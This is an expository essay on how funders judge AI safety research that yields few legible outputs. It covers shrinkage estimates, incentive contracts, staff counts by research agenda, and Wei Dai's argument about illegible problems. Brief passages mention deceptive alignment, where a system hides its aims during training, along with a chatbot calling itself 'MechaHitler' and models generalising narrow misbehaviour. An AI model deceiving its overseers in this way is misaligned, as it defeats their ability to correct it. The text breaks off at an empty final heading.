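# Funding AI safety research that produces few visible results

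## What counts as a legible output, and why funders look for one

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. A large part of it, alignment research, studies how to make these systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Foundations, AI companies and governments fund the work, and they have to choose projects before anyone knows what the results will be. Many projects produce a paper, a dataset or a piece of software. Others clarify a problem, find the flaw in a plan or show that an approach does not work, and leave very little to look at. Some researchers believe that funders and employers pass over such work and that this harms everyone. One could also argue that a funder who sees no results has good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

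Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Owen, have each just finished a one-year grant. Ruth has built a benchmark (a standard set of tests for AI models) and written a paper about it. Owen has concluded that a safety plan several research groups mean to follow rests on a false assumption, and he has a twelve-page memo and a lot of discarded notes. If he is right, his work can save those groups from wasting their time, and that could easily be worth more than another benchmark. But the funder's programme officer can look over Ruth's work in an afternoon. To check Owen's, she would have to understand the plan about as well as he does, and she may find that its supporters think he has misread it.

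### The terms

Ruth's benchmark is a legible output, meaning a result that someone outside the work can check and compare at low cost. Papers, datasets and software tools usually qualify too. The definition concerns the cost of checking and leaves quality open: plenty of legible outputs are worth nothing. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a catalogue of the field's research agendas, uses the word in nearly this sense, for "things you can write a paper on already", and its compilers concede that they try to include early, illegible work and mostly fail. (A legible problem is something else. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* uses that phrase for a safety problem that company leaders and policymakers can readily understand, and a researcher may well do illegible work on a legible problem.)

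The political scientist James C. Scott popularized the word "legible" in *Seeing Like a State*. He had set out to explain why states keep trying to settle nomads, and he came to see these efforts as attempts to make a society legible by arranging people so that officials could tax them, conscript them and prevent rebellion. In his main example, foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony learned to estimate the saleable timber in a forest from tables built around a standard tree. They then planted forests to fit the tables, with trees of one species, often Norway spruce, all the same age and in straight rows. The first crop grew well. The damage took about a century to show because the first spruces had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Over two or three generations, production fell by 20 to 30 percent.

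The same worry applies to research. A funder who counts papers may end up with a field organized around producing papers, and may be pleased with it for years. But Scott blamed the great disasters on simplification combined with overconfident planners, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist, and a foundation that turns down a grant is far from that. A pension system, for example, can't be run on local knowledge, and Scott himself thought such simplifications were as vital to welfare and freedom as to tyranny.

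Owen's memo is conceptual research, which uses mainly argument and informal models to work out what the alignment problem is and which ideas could solve it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines much the same category by how people judge the work. They think and argue until they reach a view, and no later result shows who was right, whereas experiments and proofs settle many disputes in physics or biology. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. Within alignment, he includes criticism of approaches that nobody can test yet, which is roughly what Owen wrote.

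The boundary moves over time. Deceptive alignment (an AI system behaving well in training so as to hide other aims) used to be studied only through arguments, and Carlsmith notes that researchers have since become better able to test some of them. The boundary is also blurry. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science relies on conceptual work far more than the division suggests. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found wildly different figures, which a reader could not interpret with more data alone.

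Diagnostic research tests whether a plan, assumption or research agenda is sound, and a negative answer is useful. It overlaps with conceptual research, but someone who trains a model and shows that a safety technique fails has also done diagnostic research, and will probably get a decent paper out of it. Owen relied on argument rather than experiment, so he has less to show for his work.

A line of work is underfunded when an extra dollar would do more good there than where it goes now. A small share of the budget doesn't prove that work is underfunded, and neither does a high opinion of it among the people who do it. Whether Owen's result counts as legible depends on who has to recognise its value, when, and on what evidence.

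### Why a sensible funder turns Owen down

Suppose that Ruth and Owen both apply for another year. From experience, the funder expects an average project to be worth 10, in whatever unit it uses for the good done by a grant of this size. Its cutoff is 14, because the same money could do that much good elsewhere. (In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) asked how Open Philanthropy, the foundation he co-founded, should set this cutoff for a grant it has already investigated.) On a first reading, both proposals seem to be worth 20.

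A careful funder writes down 20 for neither. Any reading of a proposal mixes real merit with error, and a proposal that looks unusually good has probably had some help from the error. So the funder starts from 10 and moves towards 20 only as far as the evidence warrants:

estimate = 10 + reliability × (20 − 10)

Reliability runs from 0, where the reading is pure noise, to 1, where it is exact. If the evidence about Ruth's project has a reliability of 0.8, the estimate for her project is 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18, and she gets the grant. If the evidence about Owen's project has a reliability of 0.2, the estimate for his is 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 12, and he does not get it.

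*Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), from the charity recommender GiveWell, sets out the general argument. It starts from the observation that most people would trust a restaurant with two hundred reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary average reviews to every beer's score, so a beer with forty real reviews gets a weight of 0.8 on its own ratings, and a beer with two or three gets about 0.2. Ruth is like the beer with forty reviews, in that a funder has enough evidence to judge her mostly on her own record.

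Charities have no reviews to count, so GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, to work out a version with bell curves. In that version reliability is the variance of true project values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. If true values spread around 10 with a standard deviation of 5, an error with a standard deviation of 2.5 gives a reliability of 0.8, and an error of 10 gives 0.2. The rest follows by arithmetic:

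| | Reliability 0.8 (Ruth) | Reliability 0.2 (Owen) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for a proposal that looks like 20 | 18 | 12 |
| How good a proposal must look to reach 14 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of all such proposals that reach 14 | 19% | 4% |
| Most that certainty about the true value is worth, on a $100,000 grant that looks like 20 | about $200 | about $7,000 |

Owen may be right to feel unfairly treated. About a third of proposals in his position are worth more than 14, and his could be worth 25. But the funder can't tell which proposals those are. If it funded all of them, it would get an average of 12 from each instead of the 14 it could get elsewhere, so refusing is the correct decision given what it knows.

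The effect across a whole field is still large. In the third row of the table, two hypothetical groups of projects have the same spread of true value, yet the funder backs the legible ones about five times as often. A low share of funding for illegible work is therefore weak evidence that it is underfunded. Each refusal could be sensible, and an extra dollar spread over illegible proposals that nobody can tell apart could do less good than it does now.

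Better information could change the answer. The funder can pay a specialist to read the memo, or get a supporter of the plan to argue with Owen in front of her. Either makes sense only if what she learns could change her decision and the expected gain exceeds the cost. Certainty about Ruth's project is worth very little, since the funder would almost surely back her anyway. Certainty about Owen's is worth about one unit of value, or $7,000 on a $100,000 grant, and a real review is worth less because it leaves some doubt. A few thousand dollars buys a few days of an expert's time, which may be too few to follow a year's thinking. On a $1 million grant, certainty is worth ten times as much, and a serious review starts to be worth its cost. A review is also worth more if it shows the funder whose judgement to trust next time.

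A funder has to guess most of the inputs to this argument. GiveWell acknowledges that BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for choosing ten imaginary reviews, and that its rankings changed dramatically when it changed the number. For a charity, it is also unclear which other charities should supply the average. The figure of 0.2 for Owen is even less certain, because it depends on the reader as much as on the memo. Someone who has worked on the plan might read the same twelve pages with a reliability of 0.6, which would put Owen at 16 and get him the grant. Any reliability above 0.4 would be enough. When a funder calls a body of work too uncertain to support, the uncertainty may come from her staff's limited ability to judge it. And if a few projects are worth a hundred times the average, a funder who assumes bell curves will discount very high estimates too much.

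### What happens to the researcher's time

So far the projects have been fixed and the funder has merely chosen among them. Researchers notice what gets chosen, though, and they adjust.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Its first example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covers. In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task and receives a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured performance. Because the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a bonus for one reduces the effort put into the others. The worker also enjoys working, up to a point, so a fixed wage alone still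 gets some work done.

Suppose a researcher has ten units of effort to divide between measured work, such as papers and benchmarks, and unmeasured work, such as checking whether the plan makes sense. Each unit spent on measured work is worth 1 to the funder, and each unit spent on unmeasured work is worth 3. If grant renewal depends only on measured work, the researcher puts all ten units there and the funder gets 10. If the researcher has a flat salary and divides the effort evenly, the funder gets 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20.

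The example assumes that total effort stays at ten units whether or not any reward depends on it, that the researcher is willing to split the time evenly, out of interest or because the funder asks, and that the funder is right about the values of 1 and 3 per unit. Spending all ten units on unmeasured work would yield 30 on these figures, though in practice the tenth unit is unlikely to be as productive as the first. The assumption about effort matters most. An even split yields an average of 2 per unit, so the flat salary stays ahead until the researcher's total effort falls by half.

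Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for one special case. A homeowner hires a builder for a job that is worthless if done without care. Nobody can measure the builder's care, but it is easy to measure whether he finishes on time. The best contract then pays no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk. Any bonus would lead him to put all his effort into speed and none into care. Without one, he does not mind how he divides the hours he is happy to work, so he will divide them as the owner asks.

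For milder cases they give a formula for the best bonus on measured work. The bonus is positive only if one more unit of measured work is worth more than the unmeasured work it displaces. If a unit of measured work is worth 1 and a unit of unmeasured work is worth 3, a bonus does net harm once each measured unit displaces more than a third of an unmeasured one. But if hard thinking about a plan makes the next experiment easier to do well, the two kinds of work support each other, and the case for rewarding the measured kind gets stronger. Which of these holds in alignment research probably varies from person to person.

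Strong incentives suit work whose important parts can all be measured, but they do damage elsewhere. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. A funder could pay Ruth by results and Owen by the month. A grant that demands both a benchmark and deep thought from the same person will tend to produce the benchmark at the expense of the thought. Holmstrom and Milgrom would also expect Owen to face tighter rules about side projects, since he has no bonus to keep him on his main work.

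All of this assumes the employer has already found the worker. A flat salary is a good contract to offer Owen, but a terrible one to offer someone who only resembles him.

### Other people to answer to

Even a programme officer who trusted Owen would have to explain funding him to a board, a donor or a sceptical public. Open Philanthropy's writing on "hits-based" giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few great successes, counts it as a strength of philanthropists that they can support work that takes deep knowledge to appreciate and is hard to justify to a wide audience. But explaining such work takes a lot of time. Open Philanthropy's *How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* reports that two blog posts on why AI risk was an outstanding cause for philanthropy took their author more than 70 hours, plus time from many colleagues, and gave only a broad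 outline of the reasoning. Those posts covered an entire cause, and no one will spend as long on the public case for one memo, whereas a paper in a good venue gives the funder a public case without the extra work.

Researchers have their own reasons to want published papers. The alignment researcher adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, observed that machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment work. Workshops took some of it, but workshop papers count for little when universities hire or give tenure. Ryan Carey, whom adamShimi quotes, defended the conferences but granted that two of the field's notable theoretical papers were very hard to publish: "Logical Inductors", on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and "AI safety via debate", on having AI systems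 argue in front of a human judge. Carey thought this difficulty was worth accepting for a place in a prestigious field. A researcher on a one-year grant has little choice but to accept it too, because they will need another job whatever the funder thinks.

Negative findings are even harder to publish. Journals in many sciences favour positive results, and an argument that a plan will fail mainly interests the people pursuing it, who are also the natural reviewers. If they accept the argument and drop the plan, the paper no longer has a live subject. Owen's greatest success might be a ten-minute conversation that leads three groups to quietly do something else, and no one will cite that. It is hard to say how often this happens in alignment research, because it leaves little public record.

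### The case for asking to see something

The best argument for legible outputs is that funders are easy to fool and often fool themselves. A third applicant might write as well as Owen but be wrong. He too submits a twelve-page memo claiming that everyone else has missed something. A funder who decides to trust deep thinkers will fund both men, and over time she will fund more people like the third applicant, because her policy rewards applicants for seeming deep without testing whether they are right.

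GiveWell has argued that if donors simply follow the highest estimate of value, however poorly grounded, charities do best by announcing an ambitious programme and disclosing nothing that might lower the estimate. Donors also lose their reason to investigate big claims based on thin evidence, which most need investigating. In AI safety the claims get very big, since an applicant can always say that human survival is at stake. GiveWell worked out how to adjust a claimed value of X when the likely error is as large as X, on a scale where ordinary actions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01, and the larger claim ends up counting for less. This assumes that the error grows in step with the claim, which seems fair when the claim has no evidence behind it.

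Funders can't easily escape this problem by relying on good judges, either. Carlsmith thinks some conceptual alignment research has been important, but he still rates the human record of evaluating such research as pretty weak compared with that of the sciences. He points to widespread and persistent disagreement among alignment researchers about which existing work is good. A programme officer who feels sure that Owen is brilliant should ask how she would feel if she had met the impostor first.

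This argument supports asking for evidence that an outsider can check more strongly than it supports asking for papers. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until late 2025) says that it does not require conventional validation, because many worthwhile activities are hard to test in advance, but that it tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs". Owen could meet some of that demand by stating before he starts which assumption he means to examine and what would persuade him that it holds, and by getting a written reply from someone who believes in the plan. These steps would not prove him right, though the impostor would find them uncomfortable. They also would not help a researcher who does not yet know what the question is, as is often the case at the start of conceptual research.

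The same suspicion should apply to Ruth. Her funder can check in an afternoon that the benchmark exists, runs and gives the scores in the paper, but working out whether a better score makes any AI system safer may take an argument as long as Owen's. If the funder has confused these two questions, the true reliability of the funder's evidence about Ruth might be 0.3, which gives an estimate of 13, and Ruth should not have got the grant either.

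## How much support conceptual alignment research gets, and whether it is too little

People who say that funders neglect conceptual alignment research are usually making three claims: it gets little support, it should get more, and it gets little because its results are hard to see. Counting people and money can test the first claim. The second depends on what one more dollar would achieve. As Owen's case showed, it could be false even if the other two were true.

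### Staff by research agenda

Arb Research's 2025 catalogue sorts a year of technical work, up to the end of November 2025, into about 70 agendas. For most of them it also guesses how many people work on each full-time. Conceptual research falls mostly under "Theory", a group of nine. The group includes agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised reasoning and agency. It also includes natural abstractions, which looks for a theory of how minds form concepts and whether one mind's concepts translate into another's. For comparison, interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model, and evaluations researchers test what models can do and how they behave. Adding up the entries gives these totals:

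| Group in the catalogue | Agendas | Full-time staff, added up | Outputs listed | Agendas with a named funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 9 | 14–73, with no estimate for agent foundations | 65 | 2 |
| Multi-agent work | 6 | 40–65 | 62 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 384–934 | 202 | 12 |
| Evaluations | 12 | at least 361 | 183 | 12 |

Interpretability has fifteen times as many staff as theory at the midpoints of the ranges, and five times as many even if we take the lowest estimate for interpretability and the highest for theory. One interpretability agenda, which tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models, has 100 to 200 people, more than the upper estimate for the whole theory group. The table leaves out the company teams that adjust models' behaviour after their initial training, which Arb Research puts at more than 500 people "in some sense".

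These totals are rough. The compilers say they are not specialists in most of the field and spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, one of the groups covered, found that they had listed three of its works under titles that did not exist. The totals also count some people twice, since "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 staff. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a separate count, puts the whole technical field at about 600 people, fewer than the upper total for interpretability alone. Halving the interpretability range would still leave at least 192 people, more than twice the highest figure for theory.

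The theory group also matches conceptual research only roughly. Some of its researchers prove theorems, which other mathematicians can check, and some conceptual work is listed under other headings. The multi-agent group contains a good deal of it, including work on what people should be trying to align. Adding that whole group and a small agenda on how the brain produces social and moral instincts raises the total to between 55 and 143 people.

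Arb Research acknowledges that its catalogue mostly captures work one can already write a paper on, which also affects the count. The catalogue covers papers and blog posts but not documents that circulate privately, so it would not include Owen's memo. The compilers listed organisations with no public technical output that year at the end, without a staff estimate, even when they knew the organisations were active. Staff who publish nothing are therefore likely to be missing, and conceptual researchers are probably overrepresented among them. But to close the gap with even the halved interpretability figure, the catalogue would need to have missed more than a hundred full-time theorists. That is hard to believe in a field of about 600, though it could easily have missed a few dozen.

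In the outputs column, however, interpretability has only about three times as many entries as theory. This is partly because the compilers went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and counted many of its essays, so theorists who post essays are quite visible in this catalogue. The admission matters most for people like Owen, who tell three research groups something useful but post nothing.

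### What the funding figures leave out

Money is harder to divide up by agenda. Arb Research doesn't collate funding figures and mostly names funders without sums. It names funders for only two of the nine theory agendas. The UK's AI Security Institute funds one that tries to prove a safety process would work if it had unlimited resources. The other is the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems they want. Its funders are the same institute, ARIA (another British government agency), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. An agenda with no named funder may still have money. The reverse-engineering agenda has none listed either, but it clearly has funding for its 100 to 200 people.

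Grant records can make a research field look far less supported than it is. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million in recorded grants for interpretability and calculated that the field received 37 times the scientific attention that sum would predict. A million dollars might pay ten researchers for a year, but AI companies employ many others, whose salaries aren't recorded as grants.

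Grants from Open Philanthropy, a major funder, give a better idea of how philanthropic money is divided. According to Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong found that Open Philanthropy granted $28 million for technical AI safety in 2024, with 68 percent going to evaluations and benchmarking. That leaves about $9 million for everything else, including interpretability and all theoretical work. These figures are second-hand and cover only one funder in one year, and the wiki used a language model to check them against the original post.

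More recent overviews don't settle the matter. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, covers who gives money, but warns that many figures are best guesses and that some sums may appear twice. A footnote in the forum version explains that the entry for Coefficient Giving uses only public grants. The compilers did not know how much the foundation gave to AI safety privately, in a year when its total giving was reportedly around $1 billion. Those private grants could include a lot of conceptual work or none.

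According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. Some of the government money goes to theory. For example, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR (2026) announced $165,000 each for four alignment projects that draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

### Wei Dai's argument

These figures can't show that conceptual work deserves more support. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted in November 2025, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave a reason to think that some of it does. He considers which problems are legible to company leaders and policymakers, and he judges work by its effect on the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.

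Dai starts from the premise that leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a problem they understand looks unsolved. Solving such a problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves researchers less time to solve the problems leaders don't understand, which don't delay deployment. He concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work that makes AI more capable.

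Suppose a company will deploy its system as soon as it solves a legible problem, one its leaders understand, which takes 40 researcher-years. A second problem, which they don't understand, takes 30. With five researchers on each, the second problem is solved after six years and the company deploys after eight. If five recruits join the first team at the start, the company deploys after four years, when the second team has done only 20 of its 30 researcher-years. The recruits have made the deployment unsafe, even though they did everything asked of them. If someone had made the leaders understand the second problem, they would have waited until it was solved in year six.

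Dai adds that a problem obscure to leaders is more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and so to be neglected. Even if someone solved it, the solution might never be used in a deployed system, because nobody in charge would see the need for it. He therefore gives making obscure problems legible a higher priority than solving either legible or obscure ones, and says that making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it. In a comment, he says that once a problem becomes legible, further work on it can start to do harm, so people who care about extinction should be ready to move on to other problems.

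Dai listed his own candidates in a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. One is that AI could give people enormous power, such as control over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, and that this power could corrupt their values. Another is that human morality often comes from contests for status, which amplify fairly random parts of what people care about, so an AI that faithfully served people's moral views might do frightening things. Neither problem would show up as an error on a benchmark. He admitted to some hopelessness about conveying all the problems on his list to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort.

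### Would leaders wait?

Several readers doubted the premise about leaders. One wrote that alignment problems plainly remained unsolved, yet he saw no sign of important people moving to halt development. He mentioned that xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". About a week after that incident, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. But one contract is weak evidence, and Dai's argument only requires that leaders sometimes hold back.

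Dai's argument still depends heavily on the premise. If the company in the example deploys in year four whatever happens, the five recruits solve the legible problem by then without leaving anyone else less time, so their work only helps. Making the second problem legible achieves nothing, because the company would not wait for a solution. The argument is therefore worth taking seriously only to the extent that safety worries, rather than competition, determine when companies deploy.

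Another commenter was suspicious of the form of the argument, in which doing something plainly good is a mistake because other people will respond badly. Dai replied that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form. The commenter thought capabilities research was different because it builds the dangerous thing directly. His own objection was that work on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

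In a footnote, Dai raises a reply from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, that some obscure problems may depend on legible ones. Researchers may need the knowledge and skill that come from aligning today's models before they can learn how to align systems far more capable than people. Dai questions how strong this dependence is and asks whether there are even more obscure problems that are safer to work on. The reply seems right as a defence of practical work, but it doesn't remove the danger. If the second team in the example can't start until the first has finished, and the company deploys at that moment, the second team gets no time, so somebody has to make the second problem legible beforehand.

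Problems may also become legible as AI advances. Seeing a more capable system deceive its users would do more than an essay could to convince people that deception needs research. If this usually happens, researchers should work on problems that leaders don't yet see but will see before deployment, and have solutions ready. This is a good reply for problems that show up in a model's behaviour, but a poor one for the corrupting effects of power, which might become obvious only after someone has the power. Dai says that some of the problems he has raised have become more legible over the years and that others remain obscure to many important groups.

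Another commenter replying to Dai welcomed lists of neglected problems but suspected that people had neglected many of them for good reason. He thought legibility might track importance fairly well, in which case Dai's argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". He also thought most of the philosophical problems could wait until after people had built a very capable AI, provided it was corrigible, meaning that people could still correct it. But he granted that someone would have to decide when and how to correct it, and that public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones.

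Dai's argument is therefore a conditional case for one kind of conceptual work, explaining neglected problems to people who can act on them. It is a weaker case for supporting a researcher who spends ten years on the theory of agency and persuades nobody, since Dai doubts that solutions to obscure problems will get used. It also has little bearing on illegible work on problems that leaders already understand, which could include Owen's memo.

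### Advocates make the opposite complaint

Some advocates believe that AI safety grant-makers give too much to research and too little to political advocacy, such as explaining a problem to a senator. One advocate estimates that US AI governance has three researchers for every advocate, and counted about four research-minded people for every political one on the teams that award the grants. On this view, the field already has a dozen good policy ideas that nobody is turning into draft legislation or taking to Congress, but grant-makers keep paying for more because they have research backgrounds and feel comfortable judging research.

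This complaint doesn't fit the idea that funders simply reward whatever they can count. Advocates can count their meetings with officials, the bills they help edit and their press mentions, while working out whether a governance paper made the world safer is about as hard as tracing the effects of Owen's memo. If the advocates are right, grant-makers prefer work they know how to judge, and those who used to be researchers know how to judge papers. The two complaints are compatible, because such a funder could easily neglect both the advocates and Owen.

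The available staffing figures can't confirm the advocates' ratio. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical staff doubled from about 300 to 600 between 2022 and 2025, while non-technical staff grew from about 100 to 500. Its non-technical dataset covers 489 people at 45 organisations, but it groups policy, governance and advocacy together. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that funding for governance outpaced publications, so funders in that area, at least, don't seem to have waited for many papers to appear.

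Some advocates want grant-makers to publish scoring rubrics, as funders of homelessness services in the United States do. One rubric gave a rehousing programme up to three points for enrolling its clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing the apartments it had pledged. Such a rubric would help advocates and probably hurt Owen. The homelessness funders partly solved the problem of outcomes they couldn't measure by describing them in detail and averaging the scores of independent judges. But judges of conceptual alignment work would first have to be able to follow the argument.

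### Little, too little, and the cause

Few people are paid to do conceptual alignment research. It probably gets little funding too, because salaries are a large part of the cost of research.

Whether conceptual alignment research gets too little support is unresolved. One argument that it does is that the first few dozen people in a research area probably achieve more per head than the five-hundredth person in another. This assumes that the two areas are about equally promising, which critics dispute. It also assumes that a lack of money is what limits the work. The learning-theoretic agenda has four named funders but an estimated staff of only three. The grants may be small, but it seems at least as likely that few people can do the work. In that case, extra money would do little until somebody trained more people, which depends partly on what employers and training programmes look for.

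The answer can also change when funders have more money, even if the research stays the same. The funder rejected Owen's project because its estimated value was 12 and the cutoff was 14. Some people in the field expect AI safety funders to have far more to give in the next few years. If the new money lowered the cutoff to 11, the same project would deserve a grant on the same evidence. Funders should therefore reconsider conceptual work that they were right to reject when they had less money.

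There is some evidence that illegibility reduces support. Arb Research's compilers guess how hard a version of the alignment problem each agenda is meant for. They list reverse-engineering models as aimed at the worst case, along with two theory agendas that have 1 to 10 people each. One studies how an AI system could modify itself without changing its goals, and the other looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do. Optimism about alignment can't easily explain why reverse-engineering has so many more people than either of these, but it also has experiments and results that an outsider can look at. New research can also grow very fast when its experiments are clear. Researchers found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave generally, and within about a year this work had 10 to 50 staff, 17 listed outputs and more than $1 million from Coefficient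 Giving.

But this evidence also fits other explanations. AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models behave well and to understand them, and would employ people to do this even if every theory paper were clear. Experimental skills are more common than the skills theory needs. Some people have studied the theory agendas closely and think they won't work, and Arb Research links to published critiques of several. Dai cites a philosopher who thought certain philosophical problems in alignment were important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. Those researchers may not have understood the problems, or they may have understood them and been unimpressed.

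Some research does get substantial funding even though its questions are hard to settle by experiment. Forethought, which studies how to navigate the transition to a world with very advanced AI, received the most money through regranting of any project on Manifund's list of those funded in 2025. Illegibility is probably part of the reason conceptual alignment research is small, but a headcount can't separate it from the other reasons. A better test would be to see what funders decided about particular illegible projects after paying people to examine them closely.

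## What studies of science funding have found about uncertain research

AI safety is a young field with too few public grant records to compare its patient and demanding funders statistically. Biomedical research is far larger, and economists have followed its grants for decades. Some of their findings would help Owen, though their data don't include researchers like him.

### Two ways to pay a biologist

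Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American research charity, with similar scientists who relied on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. The NIH's standard project grant is called the R01, and its terms differ from HHMI's in several ways:

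| | NIH standard grant (R01) | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually three to five years | Five years, renewable |
| What the money is for | A particular project, with aims set out in advance | Whatever the scientist decides to study |
| First review | Much like any later one | Lenient |
| If renewal fails | The money stops | The money tapers off over two years |

HHMI's nominal five-year term is no longer than a long R01. But an HHMI scientist whose first years go badly will probably pass the first review, and one who fails it can still count on some funding for about seven years in total. An R01 holder who wants to avoid a gap in funding has to apply for renewal before the grant ends, using whatever results they have by then.

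Manso had worked out in theory why such terms might matter. Suppose a scientist has two grant periods and a familiar method that succeeds half the time. She could also try a new method, which has a 40 percent chance of being sound and will always succeed if it is and always fail if it isn't. Using the familiar method twice yields one success on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the old one if it fails, yields 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1, so a funder who can wait should prefer the experiment. But the scientist has a 50 percent chance of a success to show at the first review if she uses the familiar method, and only 40 percent if she tries the new one. If a bad review would close her lab, she may well choose the familiar method. In Manso's model, the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate or even reward early failure, and to pay for success later. This keeps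 the incentive strong but delays it, unlike the multitask model, in which weak incentives are best for work that nobody can measure.

HHMI appoints people who already look exceptional, so comparing them with average NIH grantees would mostly measure how well HHMI picks talent. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. They used each scientist's earlier record to estimate how likely HHMI was to appoint them, and gave more weight to the award winners who most resembled appointees. Then they compared how much each group's output changed after the date of appointment, so that any fixed difference in talent would cancel out.

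On these estimates, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39 percent and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Appointees also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that were cited less, after adjusting for age, than the author's least cited paper from before the appointment. They changed topics more than the comparison group did, and their papers had more novel keywords.

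Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign that appointees made riskier bets. That seems a little generous, because a scientist who published 39 percent more papers in the same mix as before would also have about 39 percent more flops. The hits are harder to explain this way, because they rose more than twice as fast as total output. The change of topics is also better evidence of exploration than the flops are.

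Selection may still account for part of the effect. The weighting balances only what the economists could observe, such as past papers and grants. HHMI's selectors may also have known about, for instance, a candidate's promising unpublished result, in which case the jump would have come anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of patience from that of HHMI's other benefits. HHMI pays generously, and its title carries prestige, which probably attracts good students and perhaps citations. These factors seem unlikely to explain all of a near doubling in top papers, but how much they contribute is unknown.

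HHMI gave these long grants to scientists who already had successful careers and published papers that anyone could read. It still reviewed their work every five years, so it postponed the demand for legible output rather than dropping it. Owen, with only one memo to his name, would not have been selected. For a funder of AI safety, the result is a good reason to give proven researchers longer grants, but it is hardly any help in choosing among people who have not yet proved themselves.

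### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how reviewers scored proposals in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers, about two thirds of whom had never published on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it. They rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, giving 2,130 scores in total.

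A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords, and the team measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in an article in the PubMed database. Other things being equal, the most novel proposal scored about 2.7 points below the least novel one. Proposals in the most novel fifth accounted for most of this gap. Among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score.

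Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random but could not randomize novelty, so their estimate of the penalty for novel proposals depends on adjusting for topic, the applicant's record and features of the proposal such as the number of references. Without those adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also uses only the 689 scores for which they had full information about the applicant. They point out that adding controls generally made the penalty larger, which is somewhat reassuring, but concede that very novel projects may simply be worse on average.

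The reviewers gave the most novel proposals lower scores on average, and those scores were as spread out as the rest. Ordinary caution would not produce this pattern. The careful funder who marked Owen's proposal down would have marked a weak-looking one up on equally poor evidence, leaving the average unchanged. A funder who discounts such scores for uncertainty may be penalising novelty twice.

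Because reviewers were assigned at random, the study could also test how their expertise affected scores. Reviewers whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults, and they found signs that specialists are also better at telling good proposals apart. This matters for the advice to pay a specialist to read Owen's memo. If a generalist reviews Ruth, Owen starts about a point behind whatever the quality of his memo. The funder should compare the specialist's score for Owen with that specialist's scores for other work.

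Specialists alone may not be enough. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 354 evaluators assessed 101 solutions to a NASA robotics challenge. It concludes that organisations recognise innovations better when their evaluators differ in expertise, and singles out evaluators whose knowledge spans several domains. For Owen, that might mean asking both someone who works on the plan and someone who knows the neighbouring theory but has no stake in it.

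### How long recognition takes

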